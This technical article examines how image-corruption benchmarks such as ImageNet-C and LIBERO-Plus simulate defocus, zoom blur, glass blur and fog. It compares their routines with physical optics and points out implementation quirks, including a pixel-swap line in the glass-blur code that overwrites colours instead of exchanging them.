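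Blurring a striped shirt or a keyboard with a disc can leave faint stripes, some with light and dark swapped. A neural network might likewise use the faint stripes, or be misled by the swapped ones. A test with Gaussian blur would reveal neither effect. I expect the choice of kernel to matter much less for large objects with little texture, because both kernels have similar effects on broad shapes.

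### Kernels computed from lens designs

The disc describes the blur of an ideal lens, but real lenses have aberrations, which are departures from perfect focusing caused by the shape, material and arrangement of the glass. Coma gives a point of light a tail, astigmatism stretches it in one direction, and trefoil pulls it into a three-cornered shape. Lenses also focus different colours slightly differently, which leaves coloured fringes around edges.

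Müller and colleagues built the test set OpticsBench from such shapes. The wavefront is the surface along which the light waves leaving a lens are in step, and for a perfect lens it is spherical. Müller and colleagues describe deviations from this sphere with Zernike polynomials, a standard set of patterns on a circle that includes one for each common aberration. A Fourier transform converts the deviation into a 25-by-25-pixel kernel, with separate weights for red, green and blue. They adjust the strength of each aberration until the kernel matches the ImageNet-C disc of the same level on several measures of sharpness.

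If the disc were a good stand-in for the aberrations, models that do well on it should also do well on them. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, ranked classifiers under each kernel at level 4 and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Leaving out models trained specially for robustness, the agreement with the disc was 0.36 for defocus combined with spherical aberration, 0.34 for astigmatism, 0.29 for trefoil and 0.06 for coma. The comparison covers the 50 models that did best on the disc, which narrows the range of scores and tends to lower the agreement, so the figures probably understate the agreement across models in general.

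The same paper introduces LensCorruptions, which uses complete lenses instead of single aberrations. Müller and colleagues traced light through 718 published photographic lens designs, sorted them by sharpness and picked 100 at even steps from worst to best. They computed kernels at five distances from the image centre, because most lenses are less sharp towards the edge. Twelve classifiers, tested on 100 ImageNet categories, averaged 81.0% accuracy on clean images, 67.8% on LensCorruptions and 48.3% on OpticsBench, whose kernels are matched to the ImageNet-C discs.

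The ranking of the models changed as well. EfficientNet-B3 beat the large version of ViT under the real lenses, by 72.5% to 69.4%, but lost to it on OpticsBench, by 52.7% to 56.1%. Someone using the harsher test to choose between the two for a camera with an ordinary lens would therefore pick the worse model. These percentages depend on the assumed pixel size, since the same lens produces a blurrier image on a sensor with smaller pixels. Müller and colleagues chose a pixel size at which the finest stripes the sensor can record keep about 20% of their contrast.

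Lens designs have also replaced simple kernels in work on sharpening blurred images. *Physics-consistent deep learning for blind aberration recovery in mobile optics* (2026) takes its kernels from 109 smartphone lenses, to avoid training a network merely to undo a generic Gaussian. Lee and colleagues tested how much the kernel matters. They trained a sharpening network on images blurred with kernels from a collection of 700 lens designs, then retrained it with one part of the simulation simplified at a time. The test images were real defocused photographs, and the score, in decibels, measures how close the sharpened result comes to a sharp photograph of the same scene:

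| Training images | Score (dB, higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Full simulation | 24.74 |
| One blur for all depths | 24.54 |
| No simulated camera processing or noise, blur applied to stored pixel values | 23.49 |
| Gaussian kernels of matching size | 22.34 |

Replacing the lens kernels with Gaussians did the most harm and left the photographs visibly blurred. This is good evidence that a Gaussian models defocus poorly, but it doesn't show how well a disc would have worked. A sharpening network has to reverse the kernel, so it probably depends more on the kernel's exact shape than a classifier does.

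Using one blur for all depths worsened the result by only 0.2 decibels on average, although errors were concentrated at the edges of objects where the focus changes abruptly. ImageNet-C, LIBERO-Plus and LensCorruptions make the same simplification. It is reasonable for a car camera, where everything beyond a few metres is about equally sharp, but less so for a robot's wrist camera. With the small camera above focused at 1 metre, and the image reduced to 224 pixels, a gripper 0.1 metres away would blur across 3.6 pixels and a table 0.4 metres away across 0.6.

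## Zoom blur

Zooming a lens while the shutter is open produces streaks running outward from the centre of the picture. Moving the camera quickly towards its subject during the exposure has nearly the same effect. ImageNet-C and LIBERO-Plus both imitate zoom blur by enlarging a flat image.

### Zooming in and moving closer

In both cases, objects grow in the picture during the exposure. The scale factor $s$ is an object's size at the end divided by its size at the start. For a zooming lens, $s$ is the ratio of the two focal lengths and is the same for the whole picture, so zooming from 50 mm to 65 mm gives a factor of 1.30. If the camera instead moves a distance $a$ towards an object at distance $Z$, the factor depends on how far away the object is:

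$$
s=\frac{Z}{Z-a}
$$

A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 0.3 metres in a 10-millisecond exposure. In that time, a sign 3 metres ahead grows by a factor of 1.11 in the image, and one 30 metres ahead by only 1.01.

*Forward Motion Deblurring* (Zheng, Xu and Jia, 2013) points out that cameras on cars and bicycles mostly move forward. Its method for removing the resulting blur treats the scene as flat surfaces, each with its own tilt, because distance from the camera can vary within a surface as well as between surfaces. For example, the road just in front of a car smears, while the same road near the horizon hardly changes.

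The point that stays still can differ too. A lens normally zooms about the middle of the picture, but when the camera moves, the still point lies in the direction of travel. That point is in the middle of the picture only if the camera points straight ahead.

### The algorithm

The ImageNet-C routine, which YAMLE reproduces, works through a list of $n$ scale factors that begins with 1. For each factor, it cuts out the centre of the image and enlarges it to full size. It then adds all the enlarged copies to the original image and divides by the number of copies plus one:

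$$
\text{out}(\mathbf{x})=\frac{1}{n+1}\left[\text{in}(\mathbf{x})+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{in}\!\left(\mathbf{c}+\frac{\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{c}}{s_i}\right)\right]
$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a pixel's position and $\mathbf{c}$ is the centre of the image. For a 224-pixel image and a factor of 1.30, the routine cuts out a 173 by 173 pixel square, enlarges it to 225 by 225 and trims one row and one column. This rounding shifts the centre of the copy by about a pixel. The code uses the image's height for both dimensions, so it works only on square images.

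The enlargement uses a function from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, set to linear interpolation. Each new pixel is a weighted average of the nearest original pixels. An enlarged copy therefore contains no detail that the original lacked, whereas a camera that had moved closer would record finer texture.

Zheng and colleagues instead start from the closest view, which has the most detail, and shrink it to represent the earlier camera positions, applying a slight Gaussian blur to avoid artefacts. A shrunken copy doesn't fill the frame, so a benchmark built this way would need made-up pixels at the borders. The ImageNet-C routine only enlarges the image, so it doesn't need pixels from outside it.

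### Streak length and smoothness

In a copy enlarged by a factor $s$, a pixel at distance $r$ from the centre shows content that was originally at distance $r/s$. That content has moved outward by

$$
r-\frac{r}{s}=r\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right).
$$

At the centre, $r$ is zero, so nothing moves. The middle of each edge of a 224-pixel image is 112 pixels from the centre, so a zoom factor of 1.30 gives a displacement of 112 × (1 − 1/1.30), or about 26 pixels. In the corners, the displacement is about 37 pixels.

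The largest factor in the list sets the length of the streaks. The code writes each list as a start, a stop and a step:

| Setting | Start, stop, step | Number of factors | Largest factor | Displacement at the edge (pixels) | Weight of the unzoomed image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C level 1 | 1, 1.11, 0.01 | 12 | 1.11 | 11 | 15.4% |
| ImageNet-C level 2 | 1, 1.16, 0.01 | 16 | 1.15 | 15 | 11.8% |
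| ImageNet-C level 3 | 1, 1.21, 0.02 | 11 | 1.20 | 19 | 16.7% |
| ImageNet-C level 4 | 1, 1.26, 0.02 | 13 | 1.24 | 22 | 14.3% |
| ImageNet-C level 5 | 1, 1.31, 0.03 | 11 | 1.30 | 26 | 16.7% |
| LIBERO-Plus, strongest | 1, 1.56, 0.03 | 19 | 1.54 | 39 | 10.0% |

The weakest LIBERO-Plus setting is the same as ImageNet-C's level 1. The last row is based on the assumption that LIBERO-Plus uses ImageNet-C's routine. If it does, its longest streaks are 50% longer than those at ImageNet-C's level 5.

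The list usually excludes the stop value. The code builds each list with a function from the numerical library NumPy, and according to its documentation, rounding errors can make the function include the stop value. On NumPy's mailing list, Tom K. (2010), in *arange including stop value?*, quotes the rule that the list's length is the range divided by the step, rounded up. At level 1, binary arithmetic makes this quotient slightly more than 11, so the list has 12 factors and includes 1.11. At level 2, the quotient is slightly less than 16, so the list ends at 1.15.

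The step between zoom factors determines how smooth the streaks are. At level 5, a one-pixel bright dot 80 pixels from the centre becomes a row of separate dots 2.4 pixels apart, at 80, 82.4, 84.8 and so on up to 104 pixels. At level 1, the copies are 0.8 pixels apart and merge into a continuous line. A real zoom also produces a continuous line, because the lens passes through every factor in between.

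Scale factors are ratios, so the streaks cover the same share of the picture at any resolution, unlike the motion blur and defocus kernels, whose sizes are set in pixels. But the gaps between the copies, measured in pixels, grow with the image. In a picture 1,600 pixels wide, copies of the same dot would be 17 pixels apart at level 5, and the result would look like a series of ghost images.

For images of 64 pixels or less, the code uses stop values of 1.06, 1.11, 1.16, 1.21 and 1.26, all with a step of 0.01. At level 5, it averages copies of the image zoomed by 26 factors up to 1.25, the largest of which moves content at the edge of a 32-pixel image by about 3 pixels.

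Hendrycks and Dietterich also include zoom blur in ImageNet-P, a companion test set of short image sequences. Each sequence has more than 30 frames, and each zoom-blur frame is a slightly altered version of the one before. The test measures how often a classifier's prediction changes from one frame to the next.

### How fast the camera would have to move

Rearranging the formula for a moving camera gives

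$$
1-\frac{1}{s}=\frac{a}{Z}
$$

so the displacement at distance $r$ from the centre is $r$ times the fraction of the distance to the object that the camera covers during the exposure. Level 1 corresponds to 10% of that distance and level 5 to 23%.

If the robot arm from the section on motion blur moves straight towards a cup 0.3 metres away at 0.5 metres per second, it covers one sixtieth of the distance in a 10-millisecond exposure, and the streaks at the edge of the picture are less than 2 pixels long. To produce level 1 blur, the arm would have to move at 3 metres per second, and for level 5, at almost 7. Even with a 33-millisecond exposure, level 5 would take about 2 metres per second. A zoom lens is therefore a much more plausible source of blur this strong than an approaching robot arm.

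Many robot cameras have a fixed focal length and can't zoom, so forward movement is the only physical cause of zoom blur in their images. The algorithm's single scale factor is then wrong for most of the scene. A movement that enlarges the cup by 1.30 enlarges a wall 1.5 metres away by only 1.05, but the algorithm enlarges both by 1.30.

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) introduces Z-motion blur, a version of zoom blur that takes depth into account. The method uses a depth map, which gives the distance to each pixel, to turn the image into a cloud of points in space. It then renders the view from several positions along the camera's path, fills in surfaces hidden in the original view and combines the results. Where no depth map exists, a neural network can estimate one from the photograph, so the method also works on collections such as ImageNet.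 The blur is then only as accurate as the estimated depth, and errors are likely to show at the outlines of objects.

### The unzoomed image counts twice

Because each list begins with a factor of 1, the first "enlarged" copy is identical to the original. The routine then adds the original again, so the unzoomed image has a weight of

$$
\frac{2}{n+1}.
$$

The sharp image's weight depends only on the number of copies. It falls from 15.4% at level 1 to 11.8% at level 2, then rises to 16.7% at level 3, where the zoom step doubles and there are fewer copies. It is also 16.7% at level 5, so the most severe level contains more of the sharp image than the mildest.

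Where brightness differs by 100 grey levels across an edge, the unzoomed image alone leaves a step of about 17 grey levels in the original place at severity 5, compared with 12 at severity 2. A network that can use faint edges may therefore cope better with severity 5 than the length of the streaks would suggest. Accuracy can still fall with each increase in severity, because the streaks get longer.

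The double weight represents a lens that pauses briefly before zooming. Leaving out the extra copy of the original would lower the original's weight at level 5 to 9.1%, but the weight still wouldn't fall steadily across levels, since it would be 6.3% at level 2. Using the same number of copies at every level would keep the weight constant.

### The reported vignetting

Fei and colleagues write that higher levels of their zoom blur produce "strong vignetting", a darkening of the picture towards its edges. The formula itself doesn't cause this. Its weights add up to one at every pixel, so a plain grey image comes out unchanged.

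Zoom blur can darken the edge of some pictures, because pixels there take in content from nearer the centre. At the strongest LIBERO-Plus setting, a dark object 80 pixels from the centre leaves a dark streak that reaches the border. A bright object has the opposite effect. Fei and colleagues may only mean the contrast between a clear centre and a blurred border, which can look like a vignette. Their parameter table lists only scale factors, with no setting for darkening. Running the benchmark's code on a plain grey image would show whether the code itself darkens the edges.

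### Damage depends on where the object is

At level 5, an object 20 pixels wide at the centre of the image stays almost intact because its outline moves by at most about 3 pixels. The same object 80 pixels from the centre smears across an extra 24 pixels, more than its own width. Within 30 pixels of the centre, which is about 6% of the image, the displacement is less than 7 pixels, the length of the streak in ImageNet-C's mildest motion blur.

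Objects near the border also leave the frame as the picture is enlarged. The most enlarged copy at level 5 omits the outer 41% of the picture's area. An object 105 pixels to the right of the centre stays in view only at enlargement factors of 1, 1.03 and 1.06. Counting the extra original, it appears in four of the twelve averaged images, so only a third of its contribution remains, and content from nearer the centre makes up the rest.

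The streaks also change direction across the image, running horizontally to the left and right of the centre and vertically above and below it. A bottle at the side of the picture therefore loses its outline, while one directly above the centre keeps its long edges but has a smeared cap and base.

Photographers usually put their subject near the middle of the frame, so zoom blur probably harms classifiers less than its streak lengths suggest. Robots often have to handle objects elsewhere in the image. A single success rate under zoom blur averages over all object positions, so grouping trials by the object's distance from the centre would be more informative.

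Zoom blur also changes the apparent distances between objects. The average scale factor at level 5, including the extra copy of the original image, is 1.14, so an object 80 pixels from the centre appears 11 pixels further out, or 1.7 centimetres in the cup example. Comparing the positions of the gripper and the cup cancels the displacement from motion blur but not from zoom blur, because zoom blur also widens the gap between them by about 14%, as long as both stay within the frame.

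## Glass blur

Glass blur imitates a view through frosted or textured glass by moving individual pixels. *MNIST-C* (2019), a test set of corrupted handwritten digits, describes the effect as "locally shuffling pixels".

Glass blur moves neighbouring pixels by different random amounts, which makes a straight edge ragged as well as soft, whereas a convolution softens the edge but keeps it straight. A plain wall looks the same afterwards, while lettering or fabric breaks up into grain. Averaging many separate runs on the same picture would cancel out the grain and leave an ordinary blur. A model receives only one of these random versions, so it has to handle false fine detail as well as missing detail.

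### The routine

The routine has three parameters: sigma, a maximum offset called delta, and a number of passes.

1. Blur the image with a Gaussian kernel of the given sigma.
2. Visit the pixels one by one, from right to left along each row and from the bottom row to the top. Exchange each pixel with another at a random offset of at most delta pixels horizontally and vertically.
3. Repeat step 2 until the set number of passes is complete.
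4. Blur the image again with the same Gaussian kernel.

The offsets are slightly lopsided because the random-number function excludes its upper limit. They run from −delta to delta − 1 and average −0.5. With a delta of 1, a pixel can only stay where it is or swap with the pixel above, to the left, or diagonally above and to the left.

The loop also skips a strip along each border, delta + 1 pixels wide at the top and left and delta − 1 pixels wide at the bottom and right. At level 5, where delta is 4, these strips are 5 and 3 pixels wide.

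Here is one pass over a single row of six grey pixels, with a delta of 1 and without the two blurs:

10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60

The loop visits the last four pixels from right to left. Suppose the random offsets are −1, −1, −1 and 0. The 60 changes places with the 50, then with the 40, then with the 30, and then stays put:

10, 20, 60, 30, 40, 50

The 60 has moved three places even though delta is 1, because delta only limits the distance of each swap, and the loop can swap the same value again at its next position. A second blur with a sigma of 0.7 would then reduce the 60 to about 45, because the kernel gives 57% of the weight to the pixel itself and most of the rest to its two neighbours.

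### An exchange that overwrites

On colour images, the original code doesn't actually exchange pixels. It tries to do so in one line of Python, which YAMLE preserves as a comment and which has this form:

`a, b = b, a`

Here `a` and `b` stand for the visited pixel and its partner, which the code looks up by row and column. The array for a colour image has a third dimension, the colour channel, which the line does not index. According to NumPy's *Indexing on ndarrays*, using fewer indices than dimensions returns a view, which points to the stored numbers instead of copying them, so the view changes when the numbers do.

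Python carries out the two assignments in order. The first copies the partner's colour into the visited pixel. The second should copy the visited pixel's old colour into the partner, but the view of the visited pixel now contains the partner's colour. The partner therefore keeps its own colour, and the visited pixel's old colour is lost.

In a greyscale image stored as a two-dimensional array, a row and a column identify a single number. NumPy returns a copy of that number, so the same line swaps the two pixels correctly.

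This account of glass blur comes from reading the code, not from a published bug report, but the underlying NumPy behaviour is well known. On Stack Overflow, orlp (2021) explained why a similar line of code loses one of the two rows it is meant to swap.

Running the routine with both blurs switched off, on an image in which every pixel has a different colour, would show whether it swaps pixels or overwrites them. Swapping would preserve every colour, whereas overwriting with a delta of 1 would lose about 32% of them in the first pass. Each pixel has four chances of being copied, each with a probability of one quarter, so the probability that it is never copied is (3/4)⁴, or about 0.32.

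Overwriting also makes the lopsided offsets shift the whole picture. A true exchange moves two pixels equal distances in opposite directions, so the average displacement is zero, whereas copying moves content in only one direction. Since the offsets point up and left on average, each pixel tends to take its colour from above and to the left, and the picture moves down and to the right. With a delta of 1, each pass moves it half a pixel down and half a pixel right.

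### What the parameters do together

Two Gaussian blurs in a row add their variances:

$$
\sigma^2+\sigma^2=2\sigma^2
$$

Without any shuffling, they would therefore equal a single Gaussian blur with a sigma of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The shuffling widens the average blur further. If each of the $n$ passes adds a variance $V$, the total spread is

$$
\sigma_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{2\sigma^2+nV}
$$

Averaged over the two directions, $V$ is about 0.25, 1.5, 4.0, 7.8 and 12.9 for $\delta$ from 1 to 5. These values include colours that move more than once, which can happen when $\delta$ is 2 or more because a pixel can then copy from pixels below or to the right that the loop has already processed. If every pixel took its colour from exactly one offset away, $V$ would be the variance of the offsets, $(4\delta^2-1)/12$.

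The table applies these values to ImageNet-C and to the two endpoints that Fei and colleagues give for LIBERO-Plus. The last two columns assume that both benchmarks use the overwriting loop on colour images.

| Setting | Sigma, delta, passes | Sigma of the two blurs alone | Total spread (pixels) | Shift down and right (pixels each way) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C level 1 | 0.7, 1, 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
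| ImageNet-C level 2 | 0.9, 2, 1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet-C level 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet-C level 4 | 1.1, 3, 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet-C level 5 | 1.5, 4, 2 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| LIBERO-Plus, weakest | 0.5, 1, 3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| LIBERO-Plus, strongest | 2.5, 5, 1 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.9 |

The number of passes doesn't rise steadily with severity. In ImageNet-C it goes from 2 to 1, then to 3 and back to 2, while in LIBERO-Plus it falls from 3 at the weakest setting to 1 at the strongest. The total spread still rises at every ImageNet-C level, because delta affects it much more than the number of passes does. One pass with a delta of 5 adds about 17 times as much variance as three passes with a delta of 1.

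Glass blur spreads light slightly less than defocus blur at every ImageNet-C level. The defocus discs correspond to sigmas of 1.5 to 5. If a model does worse on glass blur than on defocus at the same level, the width of the blur is therefore unlikely to be the reason, and the random grain in glass blur is a more plausible one.

Larger offsets create more grain because they bring together colours from further apart, but the second blur removes more of it at stronger settings, so the grain doesn't simply increase with severity. If neighbouring pixels moved independently, about 41% of the grain's contrast would remain after the second blur at level 1 but only 19% at level 5. For LIBERO-Plus, the share falls from 64% to 11%.

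The shift is small compared with that from motion blur. In the example of a cup 0.3 metres from a robot's camera, one pixel corresponds to 1.5 millimetres, so at the LIBERO-Plus endpoints the cup would appear to move about one or two millimetres in each direction.

### Differences between implementations

The loop is slow. At level 5 it makes two passes over 216 by 216 pixels, which takes about 93,000 steps per image, or 4.7 billion for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Several developers have rewritten the loop to save time, and some of the new versions compute something different from the original.

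imgaug, an image augmentation library, draws all the random offsets in advance but keeps the loop and the one-line exchange. It also converts greyscale images to three channels before corrupting them, so it overwrites pixels in those too. The version in Seldon's *Source code for alibi_detect.utils.perturbation* lets the user choose sigma, delta and the number of passes freely, instead of a severity level. It has the same loop and therefore the same fault on colour images.

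YAMLE replaces the loop with arrays of the positions of all the pixels and their partners. With this kind of indexing, NumPy makes copies instead of views, as NumPy's *Copies and views* explains. The line first gives every visited pixel its partner's old colour, then gives every partner the visited pixel's old colour. Unlike in the original loop, the second step has an effect. But several pixels can have the same partner, which then gets only one of their colours. About a third of the pixels are not partners of any pixel and keep the colour from the first step.

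With the offsets from the six-pixel example, the three methods give:

| Method | Result | Values lost |
|---|---|---|
| True exchange, one pixel at a time | 10, 20, 60, 30, 40, 50 | None |
| Original loop on a colour image | 10, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50 | 60 |
| YAMLE's arrays | 10, 20, 30, 50, 60, 50 | 40 |

YAMLE's two steps move content in opposite directions, so most of the shift cancels out, leaving less than a third of a pixel per pass. Colours also can't travel along chains within a pass, which makes the average blur slightly narrower, with a total spread of about 3.9 pixels at level 5 instead of 4.5.

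Albumentations' *GlassBlur* has a default "fast" mode and an "exact" mode, which its documentation calls slower but more precise. dicaugment, a library that appears to derive from Albumentations, has the same two modes. In its source code, "fast" uses arrays of positions, much like YAMLE, and "exact" uses the loop with the one-line exchange. If Albumentations still works this way, neither mode truly exchanges the pixels of a colour image, and "exact" means only that the mode is closer to the original ImageNet-C code.

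The default settings in Albumentations don't match any ImageNet-C level. They combine the sigma of level 1 (0.7) with the delta and passes of level 5 (4 and 2), so the pixels move a long way and the second blur smooths out little of the resulting grain.

Saving a copy of the visited pixel before overwriting it would fix the loop. But the fixed code would produce different images, so its results wouldn't be strictly comparable with published ImageNet-C scores. A new benchmark could use the fixed code if it doesn't need to be compared with older results.

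### What real glass does

A pane of textured glass bends light according to the slope of its surface. Where one face of ordinary glass tilts by 2 degrees relative to the other, light changes direction by about 1 degree. If the pane is at distance $a$ from the camera and the object is a further distance $b$ behind it, the object's image moves by approximately

$$
F\,\theta\,\frac{b}{a+b}
$$

pixels, where $F$ is the focal length in pixels and $\theta$ the change of direction in radians. With a focal length of 200 pixels, a pane 0.1 metres away and a cup 0.2 metres behind it, a bend of 1 degree moves that part of the cup by 2.3 pixels. If the cup touched the glass, it would hardly move at all. This is why a hand pressed against a frosted shower door looks much clearer than the person behind it. The routine ignores depth and scrambles both equally.

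Textured glass usually has smooth bumps or ridges many pixels wide, so neighbouring parts of the image move together and the scene looks wavy or stretched. The glass blur routine instead draws a separate offset for every pixel. Frosted glass has a much finer surface, and light from one point passes through many small slopes, so the result looks more like a smooth blur with some haze than a scramble of sharp pixels.

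Elastic distortion, another ImageNet-C corruption, is in some ways a better model of wavy glass. Its code, which YAMLE also reproduces, smooths a field of random offsets before applying it, so nearby pixels move by similar amounts. At level 5, the offsets are typically about 2 pixels in a 224-pixel image. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the corruption as stretching or contracting small regions and don't connect it with glass.

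Real glass, such as a scratched or textured cover fixed to a robot's camera, also bends the light in the same places in every frame. The routine draws new offsets every time it runs, so applying it separately to each frame makes the grain flicker. A model that combines several frames could average out some of this flicker. It couldn't average out a fixed distortion, but it could learn to correct one.

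A tester can keep the pattern fixed by sampling the offsets once and reusing them for the whole task. This is fairly easy in Albumentations because the underlying function takes the offsets as a separate input. The pixel movements would still be unrelated to each other, but the pattern would stay the same from image to image, as it would with a stationary pane of glass.

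## Fog

Fog scatters light, which dims the objects behind it and covers them with a pale haze. Both effects grow with distance, so a nearby lamp post stands out while the houses behind it disappear.

### The standard model

The usual formula for the brightness of one pixel is

$$
\text{observed}=\text{scene}\times t+\text{airlight}\times(1-t)
$$

"Scene" is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, from 1 in clear air down to 0. Airlight is the brightness of fog so thick that nothing else is visible, usually close to that of an overcast sky.

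In fog of even density, every metre removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so transmission falls exponentially with the distance $z$:

$$
t=e^{-\beta z}
$$

The attenuation coefficient $\beta$ measures how thick the fog is. With a $\beta$ of 0.03 per metre, each metre removes about 3% of the light, and 74% is left after 10 metres.

Two points at the same distance have the same amount of airlight added to them, so the difference between them shrinks to $t$ times its original size. Transmission is therefore also the share of contrast that survives. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which transmission has dropped to 5%, which gives

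$$
\text{visibility}=\frac{\ln 20}{\beta}\approx\frac{3}{\beta}
$$

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) point out in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* that fog by definition reduces visibility to less than 1 kilometre, so $\beta$ is at least 0.003 per metre. They add that a single airlight value is generally valid only in daytime. At night, headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly.

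### Fog from depth maps

With the distance to every pixel, a programmer can apply this formula directly to a clear photograph. Sakaridis and colleagues did so for Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes photographed from a car, and called the result Foggy Cityscapes. They made five versions, each with its own $\beta$. The transmissions below follow from the formula:

| $\beta$ (per metre) | Visibility | Transmission at 10 m | At 50 m | At 100 m |
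|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 82% | 37% | 14% |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 55% | 5% | 0.2% |

The hard part is getting a good depth map, because Cityscapes estimates depth by matching images from a left and a right camera, and the estimates have large holes and errors. Sakaridis and colleagues first discarded depths where the matched pixels differed too much in colour. They then divided each photograph into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and treated each patch as a flat surface. If a patch had too few valid depths, they used the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour. Finally, they converted depth to transmission and smoothed the transmission map while preserving the photograph's edges.

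*Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) explains that depth differs slightly from distance. Driving datasets commonly store depth, measured from the image plane, while fog acts along the whole line of sight. At 30 degrees from the centre of the view, the line of sight is 15% longer than the depth. For a depth of 50 metres and a $\beta$ of 0.03, ignoring this would give a transmission of 22% instead of 18%. Sakaridis and colleagues corrected for this difference.

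Some photographs are unsuitable for adding fog even with a good depth map. Most Cityscapes scenes are sunny, and fog over hard shadows looks wrong. In other photographs, the method for estimating airlight picked a pixel that wasn't sky. Of the 3,475 photographs with detailed labels, only 550 had both an overcast sky and a valid airlight. The team added fog to another 20,000 photographs without applying these criteria.

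The researchers also tested whether careful depth processing improves a network that assigns each pixel to a category such as road or person. They trained the network on images with fog from different versions of the pipeline and tested it on 101 real foggy photographs. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was 37.8% with the full pipeline, 36.8% without the final smoothing, and 36.2% without the smoothing and with each hole filled with the nearest valid depth. The gain is consistent but small, given how much worse the crude version looks.

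Two later datasets reduced the remaining errors. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Foggy Scene* (2019) uses the dataset's object labels to find the boundaries between objects. This keeps depth edges sharper, and fewer surface patterns that don't mark a change in depth, such as a painted stripe on a wall, leak into the transmission map. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* avoids the problem by using computer-rendered street scenes, whose exact depth is known.

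### The ImageNet-C routine

ImageNet photographs have no depth maps, and the fog routine of Hendrycks and Dietterich doesn't need one. It generates a patchy map $F$ with values from 0 to 1, adds it to the image and scales the sum down:

$$
\text{out}=(x+d\,F)\,\frac{m}{m+d}
$$

Here $x$ is the pixel's value on a scale from 0 to 1, $d$ is the density of the fog, and $m$ is the largest value in the image. The scaling keeps every pixel from exceeding $m$. All three colour channels share the same map, so the fog is grey. The second parameter, decay, affects only the map.

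The fog map comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which computer graphics programmers have used since the 1980s to draw landscapes and clouds. The algorithm starts with a few widely spaced points and repeatedly fills in the points halfway between them. Each new point's value is the average of its four nearest neighbours' values plus a random amount, and the random amounts get smaller each time the spacing halves.

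On a 4-by-4 grid this takes two rounds. Suppose the random amounts lie between −100 and 100 in the first round and between −25 and 25 in the second.

1. Set the top left point to 0.
2. Fill the point two rows down and two columns across. The grid wraps round, so the point's four diagonal neighbours are all the same top left point, and their average is 0. A random amount of 60 makes the new point 60.
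3. Fill the two points halfway along the top row and the left column. Each has the 0 as a neighbour twice and the 60 twice, so the average is 30. Random amounts of −50 and 10 give −20 and 40.
4. In the second round, fill the four points that lie diagonally between the existing ones. Because of the wrapping, all four have the average of 0, −20, 40 and 60, which is 20. Random amounts of 8, −12, 20 and −4 give 28, 8, 40 and 16.
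5. Fill the remaining eight points from their neighbours above, below, left and right, again with random amounts of up to 25.
6. Subtract the smallest value from every point and divide by the new largest value, so that the map runs from 0 to 1.

The grid after step 3, after step 5 and after step 6 looks like this:

$$
\begin{bmatrix}0&\cdot&-20&\cdot\\ \cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\ 40&\cdot&60&\cdot\\ \cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\end{bmatrix}
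\rightarrow
\begin{bmatrix}0&4&-20&12\\ 16&28&28&8\\ 40&52&60&16\\ 44&40&16&16\end{bmatrix}
\rightarrow
\begin{bmatrix}0.25&0.30&0&0.40\\ 0.45&0.60&0.60&0.35\\ 0.75&0.90&1&0.45\\ 0.80&0.75&0.45&0.45\end{bmatrix}
$$

The thickest fog is around the 1 in the third row, and it thins out in every direction.

The original routine makes a 256-by-256 map in eight rounds and crops it to 224 by 224. YAMLE instead sets the map's width to the image's width. Because the map's width must be a power of two, YAMLE's fog function stops with an error on a 224-pixel image.

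### One transmission for the whole image

The routine looks unlike the physical model, but a little algebra turns one into the other. Let

$$
t=\frac{m}{m+d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-t=\frac{d}{m+d}\qquad\text{and}\qquad t\,d=(1-t)\,m .
$$

Then

$$
\text{out}=t\,x+t\,d\,F=t\,x+(1-t)\,mF .
$$

This is the standard model with airlight $mF$. In the physical model, transmission varies with distance and the airlight is constant, whereas the routine uses one transmission for the whole image and an airlight that varies from patch to patch.

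Most photographs contain at least one pixel near full brightness, so $m$ is about 1 and the transmission is $1/(1+d)$. The last column of the table converts this transmission to real fog with a visibility of 100 metres. The LIBERO-Plus rows are based on the assumption that the benchmark uses the same routine.

| Setting | Density, decay | Transmission | Distance with the same transmission in real fog |
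|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C level 1 | 1.5, 2 | 40% | 31 m |
| ImageNet-C level 2 | 2, 2 | 33% | 37 m |
| ImageNet-C level 3 | 2.5, 1.7 | 29% | 42 m |
| ImageNet-C level 4 | 2.5, 1.5 | 29% | 42 m |
| ImageNet-C level 5 | 3, 1.4 | 25% | 46 m |
| LIBERO-Plus, weakest | 0.5, 3.0 | 67% | 14 m |
| LIBERO-Plus, strongest | 5.0, 1.3 | 17% | 60 m |

Even level 1 removes 60% of the contrast, and the four further levels together remove only another 15 percentage points.

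Take a dark pixel with a value of 51 and a bright one with a value of 204, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. At level 5, they become:

| Fog map at the pixel | Dark pixel (51) | Bright pixel (204) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 108 | 147 |
| 0.8 | 166 | 204 |

Under the same patch of fog, the two pixels always differ by about 38 grey levels, a quarter of the original 153. Under different patches, the dark pixel can become brighter than the bright one, with a value of 166 in a thick patch compared with 89 for the bright pixel in a thin patch.

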